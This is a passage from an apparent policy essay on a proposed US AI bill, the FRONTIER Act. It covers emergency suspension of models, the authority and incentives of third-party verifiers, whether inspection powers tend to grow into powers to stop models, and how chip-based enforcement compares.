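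Only the commerce secretary could suspend the model as an emergency measure, and only for an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a present danger that it will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. A month of missing logs wouldn't normally qualify. If the verifier found such a danger, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary would then decide whether to suspend the model.

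The secretary could issue a provisional emergency order on a preliminary judgement, before anyone had completed a technical assessment. It would last at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to show the evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding. Few developers could refuse to obey either order, because a breach could cost $10 million a day and anyone who committed one wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

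The verifier might have considerable real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, if the secretary relied on its warnings, even though it would have no formal right to stop anything. Courts generally couldn't review an order until the secretary made it final, so a mistaken warning could keep a model off the market for several weeks. The hearing helps protect against this because the developer would see everything the secretary relied on and could show that the verifier was wrong.

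The verifier has reason to report anything doubtful, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction. But the developer chooses and hires the verifier, much as Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors, and may drop one that reports too many problems. The Commerce Department could order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, like the re-checks that worked in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require these to be routine or random.

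The bill leaves unclear whether verifiers can only advise developers or can also give them orders. It sets no fine specifically for rejecting a verifier's recommendation. But an organisation applying for a licence must propose a procedure for "prescribing and assessing implementation of corrective action", and a developer might not be free to refuse an action that has been prescribed. The Commerce Department would have to settle this in its regulations.

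### Do inspection powers grow?

The usual argument that checking leads to the power to stop starts from what happens after an accident. If a verifier reports a weak safeguard, the developer does nothing, and people are harmed, the public will ask why someone who knew about the problem couldn't stop it. Legislators can then easily give the verifier that power, because it already has the staff, access and expertise. Someone who wanted to regulate developers heavily might even support a modest inspection law first, expecting stronger powers to follow.

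Supporters of verification sometimes encourage this suspicion. The opinion piece *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues for the FRONTIER Act by comparing AI developers with Boeing and drug companies. Regulators can refuse to let a new aircraft fly or a new drug go on sale, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require approval before a developer releases a model, so the comparison suggests a more powerful system than the bill would create. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry objection that the auditing in a June draft was already "aggressive".

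The order of events also somewhat supports the argument. California passed a disclosure law in 2025. Within a year, Illinois' legislature had voted for compulsory audits and members of Congress had proposed a federal power to suspend models. Over about the same period, Nvidia's location software went from optional to compulsory for some customers. These changes followed several AI hacking incidents and a smuggling scandal, and one would expect powers to grow after such events.

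But individual bills have often moved the other way. SB 53 lost its audits and most of its maximum fine before it passed, and SB 813 lost even more. In SB 813's first version, as summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private organisations would have certified AI models and withdrawn the certificate from any that fell short. Judges would also have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. The final law has neither the certificates nor the presumption.

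This is decent evidence that legislators can create checkers without letting them command developers, and that developers have enough political influence to resist. It is weaker evidence about what happens after a law passes, since lobbying is most intense beforehand and none of these laws has been through a disaster. Nuclear inspectors are a better test of that, because they have worked for decades, through several crises, without gaining the right to close a reactor.

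A law can also make it harder for the government to expand its power to stop AI models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary's emergency order would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge any other such attempt in court. Congress could later repeal the clause, but only by an open vote.

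Chips offer less protection of this kind. If the same processor reports and enforces, and the chip stops working without regular updates, whoever signs the updates can switch overnight from checking the developer to commanding it. Requiring several states to sign would help, unless they all wanted the same thing. A developer might reasonably choose a verifier with wide legal access over a chip that accepts compulsory updates, even though the verifier would learn far more about its research.
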